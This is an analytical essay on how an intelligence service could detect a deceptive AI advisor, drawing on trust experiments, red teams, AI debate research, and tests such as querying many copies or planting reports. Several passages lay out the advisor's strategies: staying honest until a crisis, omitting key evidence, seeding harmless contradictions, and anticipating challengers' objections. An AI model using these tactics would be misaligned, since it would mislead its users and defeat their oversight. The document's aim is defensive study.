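Waiting for a three or higher is best. On average, rolls of three to six bring in 2 × (3 + 4 + 5 + 6) ÷ 6, or $6.00 a round, and holding on a one or two costs (1 + 2) ÷ 6, or $0.50. That leaves $5.50 a round. Since four rolls in six end the game, it lasts an average of 1.5 rounds, so the average total is 1.5 × $5.50, or $8.25.

A deceptive advisor might lose nothing by waiting, because honest answers on ordinary matters also earn it trust. If waiting costs nothing in this game, the best policy is to wait for a six, which is worth $12. The advisor would then be honest at all lower stakes, and its users would see a perfect record until the highest stakes came up.

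The risk of replacement makes waiting less attractive. If holding is free but the service has a 20% chance of replacing the advisor after each round in which it holds, the best threshold falls to four, worth about $8.33. Unpredictable replacement might therefore lead the advisor to deceive earlier, when the deception would do the service less harm. This wouldn't work if the next advisor, perhaps a later model from the same developer, had the same goal. Axelrod similarly argues that during a long peace, a government may do better to use the asset to influence the other side's defence investments than to keep it for a war that may never come. A deceptive advisor might likewise slant routine advice on what weapons to buy.

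A good record is strong evidence against a careless deceiver. Suppose an honest advisor answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly, and a deceiver who slants answers indiscriminately gets 85% right. A score of 95 out of 100 is then about 160 times as probable from the honest advisor. But a deceiver who is waiting for a crisis also gets 95% of ordinary questions right. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a 2% prior probability of this kind of deception stays at 2% however many ordinary questions the advisor answers.

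The advisor would not have to plan when to deceive. If its goal concerns only decisions about war, it has no reason to slant a summary of harvest figures. Even an honest system may behave differently in a crisis, as GPT-5.2 did under deadlines in Payne's war games. Axelrod's player can also see the stakes on the die, but an advisor might mistake a rehearsal for a real crisis and deceive its users when nothing was at stake.

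### How people use an advisor's record

Users also have to respond sensibly to the record they see. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then took advice on five of them, usually in a conversation of up to five minutes with a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They varied how often that answer was correct on the first four questions, and on the fifth the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question after a conversation.

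| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each question | Advisor right on first four | Right on two of four | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments used 123 and 128 psychology students, who had little confidence on the fifth question. With feedback, they relied less on an advisor that had been wrong, although 61% still followed it after four errors in a row. Without feedback, the advisor's record didn't affect how much they relied on it.

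In the third experiment, a harder test for the model, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have either a conversation or a one-line hint. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, on average 95%, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. With feedback, 67% of the students who had a conversation followed the model that had been helpful and 21% followed the one that had been consistently wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful model and 48% followed the consistently wrong one. The 10-point difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse advisor.

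Of the students who had seen the advisor prove right four times, 67% then let it talk them out of something they knew. Among students who never learned whether the advisor had been right, only 38% switched after an equally good record. Feedback protected people from an advisor that was always wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to one that told its first lie on the last question, as a deceiver following Axelrod's model would.

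In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited online took advice from GPT-5 or from another participant, always with feedback. Over all five questions, their final answers matched the AI advisor's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisors, perhaps because many of the humans could not explain even a correct answer well. Participants trusted the AI from the first question, and their trust fell only when feedback exposed its errors.

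People could not tell why an advisor was wrong, either. In the first experiment, students with the unhelpful advisor rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. In the second, participants noticed that the unhelpful advisor made more errors than the helpful one but followed its advice just as often. An analyst who catches a deceptive advisor in a false statement may likewise attribute it to a fault and keep using the system.

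Knowing the subject gave limited protection. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true and false arguments were about equally persuasive to someone who was 50% confident in their first answer. At 90% confidence, the false ones succeeded about 17 percentage points less often. But 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and participants who rated themselves as more expert were no harder to mislead. In the third experiment, the model persuaded 42% of students when it could argue its case and 17% when it only stated an answer. This is some reason to ask an advisor for a rating and a reference to the original report before hearing its arguments.

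These percentages don't transfer directly to intelligence work. Participants had a few minutes, two options and no reward for accuracy, and those in the first three experiments were students at one American university. Analysts have files and colleagues, and far more depends on their answers. The model also had to argue for whatever answer the researchers assigned, whereas a deceptive advisor could choose when to deceive and would often reinforce what an analyst already believed. Two earlier studies that Jones and colleagues discuss found that people can sometimes judge an advisor without feedback. In one, advisors estimated dates and gave margins of error, so a wildly wrong guess or a very wide margin could expose a poor advisor. An advisor that has to give numbers may be easier to judge than one that argues in prose.

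### When the truth arrives late or never

Analysts often lack the feedback that made the difference in these experiments. If the army goes home in spring, the warning may have been false, or its government may have planned to invade and changed its mind, perhaps because of the warning. That government has no reason to tell the analysts which happened, and its archives may stay closed for decades. An AI advisor adds another difficulty if it also summarises the reports on what happened afterwards, because it then controls the evidence about its own accuracy.

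Feedback is scarcest for crises. To be 95% confident that an advisor would mislead it in fewer than one crisis in ten, a service would need 29 crises in a row without a deception, because an advisor that deceived in one crisis out of ten would get through 29 of them honestly slightly less than 5% of the time. The service would also have to learn the truth about every one. At two crises a year, this would take more than 14 years, while developers usually release a new model within a year.

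A service can still record the advisor's forecasts as probabilities with dates, and have people who don't use the advisor establish what happened. That would expose an advisor that was often wrong or slanted all its forecasts. It would also help to score the few high-stakes questions separately, so that hundreds of routine successes don't hide them in an average.

### What vetting can add

A developer can supply something like a biography of its model, including what data it used, which behaviour it rewarded, who could alter the model and how it misbehaved in tests. A government can add trials on its own classified material, which the developer may never have seen. The continuous checks that Pistillo and colleagues want would not be enough by themselves, since the DIA reinvestigated Montes every five years and renewed her access each time. But the case for repeated checks is stronger with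 a model than with a person, because an update can change the model's behaviour while users go on trusting it for what the old version did.

The trials need some secrecy, because a model may learn about published tests from its training data, much as Montes obtained her own security file. A government could keep some of its trials secret from developers as well as models. Even secret trials may not reproduce a real crisis, so a clean result should reassure an intelligence service much more about careless deceivers than about patient ones.

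A developer is also a poor judge of its own product, for much the same reason that the German officers in Masterman's account defended their agents. After the Ames case, Deutch involved analysts and counterintelligence officers in validating agents from the start. He also announced an independent review of sensitive human reporting, under the National Intelligence Council and outside the directorate that ran the agents. The equivalent for an AI advisor would be an office that neither bought the system nor relies on it, and that has the authority to tell readers about any doubts. That office would also need a record of every assessment for which the advisor had selected, translated or summarised material. The service could then recall those assessments if it lost confidence in the advisor, which officials failed to do with the fabricator's reports on Iraq.

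## Red teams and devil's advocates

An independent office can warn readers about an AI advisor only if someone doubts the advisor, and people who rely on the same system every day may not. Intelligence services have tried to guarantee disagreement by assigning people to disagree. They often call any such group a red team, but these groups differ in what they see and who has to answer their challenges.

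| Arrangement | What it receives | What it produces | Who must listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A judgment and the evidence behind it | The best case for another explanation | Whoever issued the judgment |
| Adversary team | The adversary's position, forces and limits | A plan the adversary might follow | Commanders and the people who direct collection |
| Rival team | The same raw evidence as the first team | A separate assessment | The leader who receives both |
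| Counterdeception staff | All the evidence on a subject, over years | The case that someone is deceiving the service | Analysts and their superiors |

The devil's advocate is the oldest of these. The Vatican created the post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, according to *Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security*. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government manual, recommends the technique for challenging a single, strongly held view. In the border case, an analyst who privately expects an exercise might have to write the case for an invasion. An adversary team would instead play the army's general staff and work out how to hide an invasion inside an exercise. Collectors could use its plan to decide what to look for, such as deliveries of blood to the field hospital.

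Heuer proposed the counterdeception staff. In *Countering Strategic Deception*, Harris (1973) had found no public sign that the US government had an organised capability for detecting foreign deception. Harris later observed that counterintelligence officers worked only alongside the people who ran human sources, and that analysts had no equivalent. Heuer wanted to fill that gap for very large subjects, such as Soviet missile forces, because he thought no single analyst could make both the strongest case that assumed deception and the strongest case that assumed none. He warned that the staff should become neither an elite nor "an institutionalized devil's advocate". He did not say who would have to respond to its findings. That question turned out to be the main difficulty for the Israeli unit that came closest to his idea.

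### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments moderately support assigning someone to dissent. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled laboratory studies in which people made decisions after receiving an expert's recommendation. Some also received a devil's advocate's critique of it, and others received a critique with a counterproposal, a method called dialectical inquiry. People made better decisions with the devil's advocate's critique than with the recommendation alone, but dialectical inquiry had no significant advantage over the recommendation alone.

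In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Coulthart (2015) similarly found, from a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and signs that conflict tends to improve analysis. The review also endorsed ACH, which did poorly in the later experiments with British analysts, so the review's favourable findings may not carry over to intelligence work. RAND found that US agencies strongly promoted such structured techniques but had done little to find out whether they improved analysis.

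The studies that Schwenk pooled compare assigned dissent with no dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compares assigned dissent with sincere dissent. Some participants heard from a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others heard from a devil's advocate. Of those who heard an advocate, some knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know either way. Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions participants produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate.

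Even an advocate who agreed with the assigned position did worse, possibly because listeners discount an argument once they know the speaker was told to make it, whatever the speaker believes. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further support for their original view. Nemeth writes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that organisations want the stimulating effect of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

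The two sets of results are compatible, because an assigned critic may be better than none but still a poor substitute for a colleague who actually disagrees. An intelligence service that wants to challenge an AI advisor should therefore look first for an analyst who already distrusts the advisor's assessment of the border, and appoint a devil's advocate only if no analyst does.

### The Israeli unit

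Israeli military intelligence set up the best-known devil's advocate institution in 1974, on the advice of an official commission that followed the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. This control department was nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true". According to Al Majalla, its job was to contradict the assessments of other branches, and it had access to the same intelligence as the research branch, with which it mostly argued. American officials also tried to create a devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 war, an effort that *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* describes as largely unknown.

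The Israeli unit was sometimes right. Before the 2006 war in Lebanon, it argued from existing reports that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil’s Advocacy and Cyber Security*. Naval intelligence disagreed. A missile later hit an Israeli ship whose crew had not switched on its anti-missile system, and four people died. Leiden Security and Global Affairs counts this among the cases where the unit made an impact, but it is an odd success, because the people who most needed the warning did not act on it.

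Something similar happened on a far larger scale in 2023, before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, relaying a Channel 12 report, describes four warnings from the unit's head. He sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and spoke at a debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, but he argued that it would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

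This account comes from a letter he wrote in December 2023, when he had good reason to stress his foresight. But he gave exact dates and said the notes had gone to decision-makers across the military and political leadership, claims his superiors could easily check. The dissent seems to have been correct, and it reached decision-makers at least ten days before the attack.

His reported argument concerned Hamas's motives, while other people had evidence of its preparations. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* describes a captured Hamas plan for a cross-border assault, which officials dismissed as aspirational, and border sentries who reported what looked like training for an attack. A sergeant in the signals intelligence service also emailed a warning that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel replied to the sergeant's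 warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me", in a passage quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute. The Cipher Brief article criticises staff for circulating such reports one at a time, without context. A single paper setting out both the motive and the preparations would have been harder to dismiss, and a unit with access to all the intelligence was well placed to write one.

The unit had also shrunk to a handful of people, according to The Cipher Brief, and it had few allies. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many officers in military intelligence warned of war in 1973 and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. An internal army investigation, which the Center for Israel Education (2025) summarises, found that estimates lacked critical review, although the army had maintained an office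 for that purpose for almost fifty years.

### Betts's objection

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, had predicted much of this in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He expected the job of official devil's advocate to become a ritual. Leaders would assume that the advocate was arguing because the job required it and would listen politely without changing their minds. The advocate would also usually be wrong, because a conventional view that was usually wrong would not have lasted. Each failed objection would make the next one easier to ignore. Betts thought the post might do little direct harm, but that it could give leaders false comfort from having heard the other side.

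Al Majalla explains the Israeli unit's decline in almost the same way. The unit had to contradict a capable service, so it was bound to be wrong most of the time, and senior officials stopped listening.

Some invented figures show why compulsory dissent is such weak evidence that an assessment is wrong. Suppose the prevailing assessment is wrong one time in twenty. An advocate who objects every time will be right in 5% of cases, but the leader learns nothing from the fact that she objected, because she would have objected anyway (a likelihood ratio of 1). Now suppose she may stay silent, and that she objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the right ones. Her objection then has a likelihood ratio of 6, and the assessment is wrong in 24% of the cases where she objects. Leaders would hear from her only about one time in eight, but she would let 40% of the wrong assessments pass.

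Leaders can also judge an objection by its contents. A compulsory objection that points to an overlooked intercept is worth more than a voluntary one that repeats old worries. But Betts argues that busy people stop reading closely enough to notice.

Defenders of the Israeli unit reply that it should not be judged by its accuracy. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, gives their view that a challenger succeeds by making the main analysts compete over interpretation and state their assumptions. This is a fair answer to the complaint that an advocate is usually wrong, but it is less convincing about October 2023, when the unit did compete and the main assessment did not change. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza also concede that the unit's effectiveness depends on how much the intelligence chief trusts its head, which would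 make it least effective under the chiefs who need it most.

The Cipher Brief proposes training every analyst in devil's advocacy and other structured techniques. That would avoid relying on a lone contrarian whom everyone has learned to ignore. But training analysts in these techniques doesn't ensure that they will use them. In Coulthart's survey of 80 American analysts, one in three said they never used structured techniques.

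Other proposals would change how people respond to dissent. Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* reports that Israeli officials now want a willingness to hear junior soldiers who challenge accepted views. That willingness is hard to sustain through years when nothing happens. A rule requiring leaders who reject a dissent to write down why, and what evidence would change their decision, might last longer. The rule would not have made anyone believe the September notes, but it might have led someone to ask what the border sentries were seeing. It would soon become a formality if the advocate objected every week, which is another reason to let advocates stay silent.

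### Team B

A rival team avoids part of Betts's objection, because its members can believe what they write. The most famous example shows a different weakness.

In 1976 the director of central intelligence, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts to see the classified evidence behind the CIA's estimate of Soviet strategic forces and to write competing assessments. Two panels dealt with air defence and missile accuracy, and a third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third. Its organisers deliberately picked members known for taking a darker view of Soviet strategy than the CIA did.

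The case for the exercise was reasonable. In the 1960s, American intelligence had repeatedly underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. Team B argued that CIA analysts wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It concluded that those leaders were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

Several of Team B's specific judgments were wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn (1993), in *Team B*, points out that the team expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had 235. The team also found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for finding submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that this absence might mean such a system was already in use and American intelligence had missed it. If both finding a weapon and failing to find it count as signs of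 the weapon, no evidence can reduce the estimate.

The Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the exercise because the panel on objectives represented only one side of the debate. Nobody had set up a panel to argue that the CIA was overstating the Soviet threat. Yet a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

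### Challenging an AI advisor

None of these arrangements was designed for a case in which the suspected deceiver also prepares the challengers' reading, so what follows is inference.

How well challengers do depends heavily on what information they receive. In research on group decisions, a hidden profile is a situation in which each member of a team holds a different clue and the team can find the best answer only by combining them. *Uncovering hidden profiles* notes that teams often fail to bring out what only one member knows. A good devil's advocate might help there, because someone on the team has the missing fact. But if an AI advisor has left the officer's remark out of everyone's file, nobody on the team can supply it. The advocate can still say that "annual exercise" is too confident and ask what the radio intercepts contained about how long the troops would stay, though the objection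 will sound speculative, and an analyst with the full edited file will have a ready answer.

A rival team has the same problem if the advisor assembles the file for both teams. Both teams would probably agree that the army is exercising, and a minister would take their agreement for confirmation. Team B at least worked from evidence that its target had not selected. A service would need to send the rival team some original recordings and photographs directly from the people who collected them.

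Time pressure will push challengers to use AI. If they use the same model for research, they inherit its slant, and a different model helps only partly, since models tend to share errors. The advisor would also learn from their queries which objections they were preparing, and could answer them in its next briefing before they were raised. Veterans of the Israeli unit anticipated a related problem. In the INSS review, Sternberg and colleagues say that the growing volume of data is widening the gap between a small challenge unit and the organisation it checks, while people increasingly trust automation. In *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, published by JNS, a former Israeli intelligence officer adds that with so much information coming in, anyone attached to a false view can easily find support for it. An advisor choosing among billions of items would find that support even more easily,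 without having to forge anything.

Asking the advisor to be its own devil's advocate is the easiest option and probably the worst. A deceptive advisor could supply objections that sound serious but that any competent analyst could refute. The earlier finding that assigned dissent led people to reinforce their first opinion suggests that the exercise could leave the analyst more confident than before. Betts's worry about false comfort applies fully here, because the record would show that someone had considered the alternatives.

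Whether a challenge argues for a larger or a smaller threat matters as much as who makes it. Red teams are usually told to imagine the worst, which makes sense if the main risk is complacency. But if the advisor wants leaders to fear an invasion that nobody has planned, a team that imagines the worst will help it. The team will produce vivid scenarios, and the advisor can then supply reports that seem to fit them. A leader who hears the two agree may not notice that neither was asked to argue the other way. So the service also has to commission the case for a smaller threat from people with equal standing and access. In the border case, they would ask whether leave is cancelled every autumn and whether the trucks are carrying live ammunition. They should also have to name a finding that would make them give up their case, a requirement that would have caught the reasoning about submarine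 detection.

An adversary team may be more useful here than a devil's advocate if it plays the advisor instead of the foreign army. Its members would receive a sample of the raw reports and an instruction such as "convince the minister that this is an exercise, without writing anything false". They would soon find that burying the officer's remark is most of what they need to do. The service could then check whether the real briefing had left out the same items. A match would help people decide what to read first, though it would not prove deception, since an honest summary also leaves things out.

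Heuer's staff would be well suited to this work because it could keep its own samples of raw material and compare the advisor's omissions over many months, which no analyst with a daily deadline will do. However, the staff would face a severe form of Betts's problem, because nearly all of its suspicions will be wrong if deceptive advisors are rare. It would do better to report what the advisor left out, which readers can verify, and to allege a motive only when the omissions keep favouring one conclusion.

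### When AI systems argue against each other

An intelligence service short of people could use AI systems as devil's advocates. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. If so, a person could supervise systems that know more than they do.

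Some results on debate are encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters who had read a story that the judges had not. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single advisor, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models debate instead. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates and 60% without help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

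A story is an easy case for debate because people have no opinion about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing one. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views and about 5 for sceptics. Debate therefore helped least when people started out leaning the wrong way, which matters because a deceptive advisor would usually be reinforcing something its users already believed.

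*Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) is more discouraging. Participants knew that a model was right most of the time but not always, which is roughly what an analyst knows about an advisor. In two studies, none of the simple checking procedures had an overall advantage. Showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, so it must have done little good, or some harm, on the rest. An intelligence service might accept that tradeoff for a decision about war but not for routine work. In the second study, people who did their own online research became more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier data that had looked more encouraging and concluded that the judges probably benefited from knowing things that the models didn't. That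 advantage has been shrinking as models improve.

Disagreement without checkable evidence seems to help little, as with the split panels in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, both debaters had the full text of the story, one argued for the correct answer, and the judge could verify their quotations.

An intelligence service would find those conditions hard to reproduce. Two debaters working from a file that a deceptive advisor chose will argue skillfully about the wrong evidence. If both are copies of that advisor, they can also fake the debate. The service would need debaters from different developers, with separate access to the full archive, and a rule that they cite an original recording or photograph for every claim. A person would then have to listen to the recordings that decide the argument.

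## Looking for anomalies and testing the advisor directly

Recordings can settle an argument only if someone listens to the right ones. Intelligence services have traditionally chosen where to look by searching for anomalies, details that don't fit the rest of the evidence. They can also run an AI advisor hundreds of times under controlled conditions and examine its internal workings, which no human source would allow.

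### Why a lie should leave clues

Anomaly search depends on the idea that a false picture must differ somewhere from a true one. An army that disguises an invasion as an exercise has to hide signs of the invasion and produce signs of an exercise, and it can make mistakes in either task. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* (Porter, 2016) credits Whaley and R. V. Jones with the rule that creating a deception also creates all the clues needed to detect it. Whaley added that there are always at least two clues, one about what the deceiver hides and one about what it shows instead. Whaley and J. Busby (2002) developed this congruity rule into a method that directs collectors to the information most likely to expose a mismatch.

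In the border case, the advisor hides the officer's recorded remark and shows a confident briefing about an exercise. The briefing doesn't match the recording, but nobody will find that out without opening the archive. The briefing also expresses more certainty than a training schedule justifies, which an attentive reader could notice from the page alone.

The congruity rule is hard to test, because Whaley would never have learned of a deception that left no clues. Some scholars also doubt that the detective has the advantage. *Cyber Counterdeception*, a chapter from MITRE, cites Scot Macdonald's view that deceivers generally have it, because they keep gaining access to new tools and channels.

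Porter objects that the rule comes from battlefields and stage magic, where fakes such as inflatable aircraft take physical effort and resources, whereas a digital fake takes a few keystrokes. Investigators of a hack also depend on logs that the intruder may have deleted or rewritten. Porter would instead look for signs of the organisation behind an attack. The hacking group APT29 mostly used techniques available to any lone hacker, but it worked so fast, and recovered so quickly when defenders removed it, that only a large organisation could have been responsible.

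The objection applies to an AI advisor, which can easily rewrite a caption, but Porter's remedy doesn't, because copies of one model could do the work of a large staff without any organisation to find. A threat assessment concerns physical things, though, and rewriting a caption doesn't change what the army's trucks are carrying. If they are carrying live ammunition, a person who inspects them can still find the mismatch.

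### Comparing variation and staging tests

In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, R. V. Jones advised adding new channels and also making each channel more sophisticated, so that a false signal would not match the details of a genuine one.

In his method, as Stech and Elsässer describe it, analysts examine an anomaly through several channels and at both higher and lower resolution. They then compare it with normal data, checking the average, how much the figures vary, and whether they lean to one side. Suppose honest daily counts of trucks at a camp average 40 but range from 25 to 52, because drivers come and go and clouds hide part of the site. Invented counts that also average 40 but stay between 38 and 42 would have the right average but too little variation.

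Jones also recommended staging events that force the deceiver to reveal more. The Americans did this before the Battle of Midway, when their codebreakers suspected that the Japanese target code-named AF was Midway. The garrison there radioed Hawaii, without encryption, that it was short of water. Japanese listeners then reported to Tokyo that AF was short of water.

Stech and Elsässer suggest that Japan could have staged a test of its own. American radio traffic made the carriers appear to be in the South Pacific, so a Japanese feint toward New Guinea or Australia in late May might have shown that they weren't there. The suggestion benefits from hindsight, and the feint would have used ships and fuel, whereas staging a test for an AI advisor takes far fewer resources.

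### The auditors who missed the fraud

Someone who notices an anomaly still has to connect it with deception. According to Stech and Elsässer, analysts often blame gaps in collection or errors in processing instead. If the anomaly came from an AI advisor, they could just as easily blame an ordinary mistake.

Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues (2001), in *Detecting Deception*, studied this problem in accounting. They asked 24 partners at international accounting firms to review four cases about real companies, without telling them that all four companies had committed financial fraud. Many of the auditors failed to detect the manipulation, but a few succeeded consistently.

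Johnson and colleagues think some auditors succeeded because, when they found an inconsistency, they interpreted it in light of what the company's managers wanted and what the managers could have done to get it. Auditors rarely meet fraud in their work, so the researchers think people learn this reasoning from deception in everyday life. The researchers attribute the failures to errors in the accounting knowledge needed to apply it.

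A computer model that reasoned in this way detected the frauds. When the researchers added each auditor's errors to it, the models accounted for 84 of the 96 results, or 88%. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the errors came from the same four cases that the models had to explain. The four cases also don't measure how often the successful auditors would have accused an honest company, since an auditor who suspected everyone would have had a perfect score.

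This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI advisor, because its goal may be unknown. The analysts could consider several possible goals in turn. An advisor trying to prevent mobilisation would tend to leave out signs of an invasion, while one trying to cause mobilisation would leave out signs of an exercise. The analysts could then check which kind of report is missing more often.

### Faults, schemes and too much consistency

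ACH-CD is meant to distinguish one bad source from a coordinated scheme. Stech and Elsässer call a single bad source local deception, even if the cause is only a broken sensor, and a coordinated scheme global deception. An analyst may not be able to tell from a single report which kind is present. A camera might fail to photograph a camp because of fog or because the army is making smoke, and an agent might invent a story because he wants more money or because the other side controls him.

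Too much consistency is a warning sign, because only a coordinated scheme should distort many reports in the same direction. The American deception before Midway was consistent within one channel but had little support elsewhere. Japanese listeners kept hearing two American carriers in the South Pacific, but no Japanese aircraft saw them there after 17 May, and the carriers had no apparent objective in the area. Stech and Elsässer describe such "thinness" as typical of an invented picture, which may be detailed in only one channel.

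An AI advisor that handles every channel could supply the evidence missing from some of them. If an intercept placed the carriers in the South Pacific, the advisor could describe an unclear photograph as probably showing them there.

Like MI5's double agents, the advisor could also avoid looking too consistent. A system that has read years of genuine reports would have a better estimate than most analysts of how often such reports disagree. It could add a few harmless contradictions, such as about the number of tents, while keeping every source in agreement that the army is only exercising. An analyst who measured overall disagreement would find a normal amount.

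Honest advisors cause the opposite problem, because their summaries can look suspicious too. A fluent summary usually turns several hesitant, conflicting reports into one clear account, and copies of the same model will tend to do this in the same way at every desk. If 90% of honest summaries and 95% of deceptive ones look suspiciously smooth, smoothness has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which is almost no evidence of deception.

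Consistency therefore remains a useful warning sign in the original reports, but not in the advisor's summaries. A service could still compare how the advisor summarizes different subjects. If the original reports disagree equally often about harvests and about the border, but the advisor usually mentions the disagreement about harvests and rarely mentions it about the border, the service should find out why.

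### Asking two hundred copies

A human agent who hears the same question twice will remember his first answer. But an intelligence service that runs a model on its own computers can give the same file and question to 200 fresh copies, none of which has access to the others' answers.

The copies can't agree on a story beforehand, so the details they invent will often differ, while details from the file will tend to recur. If 180 copies cite the same intercept, it probably exists, but if they cite dozens of different ones, many are probably invented. The test is much worse at catching omissions, because copies with the same goal will tend to leave out the same remark.

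Analysts can investigate omissions by asking copies of the advisor different questions. One hundred copies could write the usual briefing, and another hundred could report what the recordings contain about how long the troops will stay. If the second group quotes the officer correctly and the first group leaves him out, the advisor didn't mistranslate the remark, but it may still have honestly judged it unimportant. The advisor can also pick up the analyst's expectations from the wording of a question. Jones warned of a similar problem with human sources, who may unconsciously colour their later reports if they learn too much about what their handlers already know.

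Repetition also shows how much the answers vary by chance. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a change in the input caused a change in the answer.

### Changing only the adversary's name

CNAS describes an experiment in which changing one feature of the test revealed that an AI agent had learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained the agent on obstacle courses with a coin at the right-hand end, and it learned to reach the coin every time. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end instead of the coin. UK AISI used the same approach when it changed the information Mythos 5 had about its target and compared how often the model attacked.

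For a threat assessment, the service could change which country is the adversary. Analysts would prepare two versions of the border file, one in which the army belongs to country A and one in which it belongs to country B. The troops, the field hospital, the officer's remark and the record of past autumn exercises would be the same in both.

The two answers needn't be the same. Country B may have invaded a neighbour six years ago, which would be a good reason to worry about it more. To allow for this, the service first asks fresh copies how likely each country is to invade, without showing them the file. It then gives the file to other copies. These are invented averages for 200 copies in each group:

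| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of invasion without the file | 5% | 10% |
| Probability of invasion with the file | 10% | 60% |
| Factor by which the file multiplied the odds | 2.1 | 13.5 |

For country A, the odds of an invasion rose from 5:95 to 10:90, a factor of 2.1. For country B, they rose from 10:90 to 60:40, a factor of 13.5. The same evidence had more than six times as much effect on the odds when it concerned country B. If the advisor had given the evidence the same weight for both countries, the probability for country B would have risen from 10% to only about 19%.

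This result would show a slant but not deception. The advisor may have learned from newspapers that country B is aggressive and be counting that reputation twice, once in its starting estimate and again when it reads the evidence. The starting estimates could also be slanted, so people should make their own without the advisor's help. The same evidence may also really mean more for one country despite the identical exercise record, for example if its army never takes a field hospital on exercises.

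Some tasks leave less room for innocent explanations. The country's name should not affect how the advisor translates "until the job is finished" or how many trucks it counts in a photograph. If it does, the service has a fault to investigate, regardless of anyone's views on country B.

The service can change the analyst's stated opinion in the same way. A flattering advisor will tend to change its conclusion to match, while a deceptive advisor will tend to keep the conclusion that serves its goal. The service can also change the reader from a clerk to a minister to see whether the advisor slants only the briefings that matter.

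Swapping the country's name convincingly takes work, because a real file also identifies the country through place names, uniforms and the language of the recordings. If the analysts miss one of these, the advisor may respond to the contradiction instead of the new name, or recognise that someone has altered the file.

### Planted reports and original documents

The service can also adapt the water message at Midway by planting reports whose meaning it already knows and seeing what the advisor does with them. Suppose it adds 40 reports of equal importance to the advisor's files, 20 suggesting an invasion and 20 suggesting an exercise. If 6 of the invasion reports and 15 of the exercise reports reach the briefing, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a hundred tries. One missing report would prove very little. The planted reports must never reach a leader who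 might act on them, so the service should run the test on copies of the system or have someone check each briefing against a list of the planted reports before it goes out.

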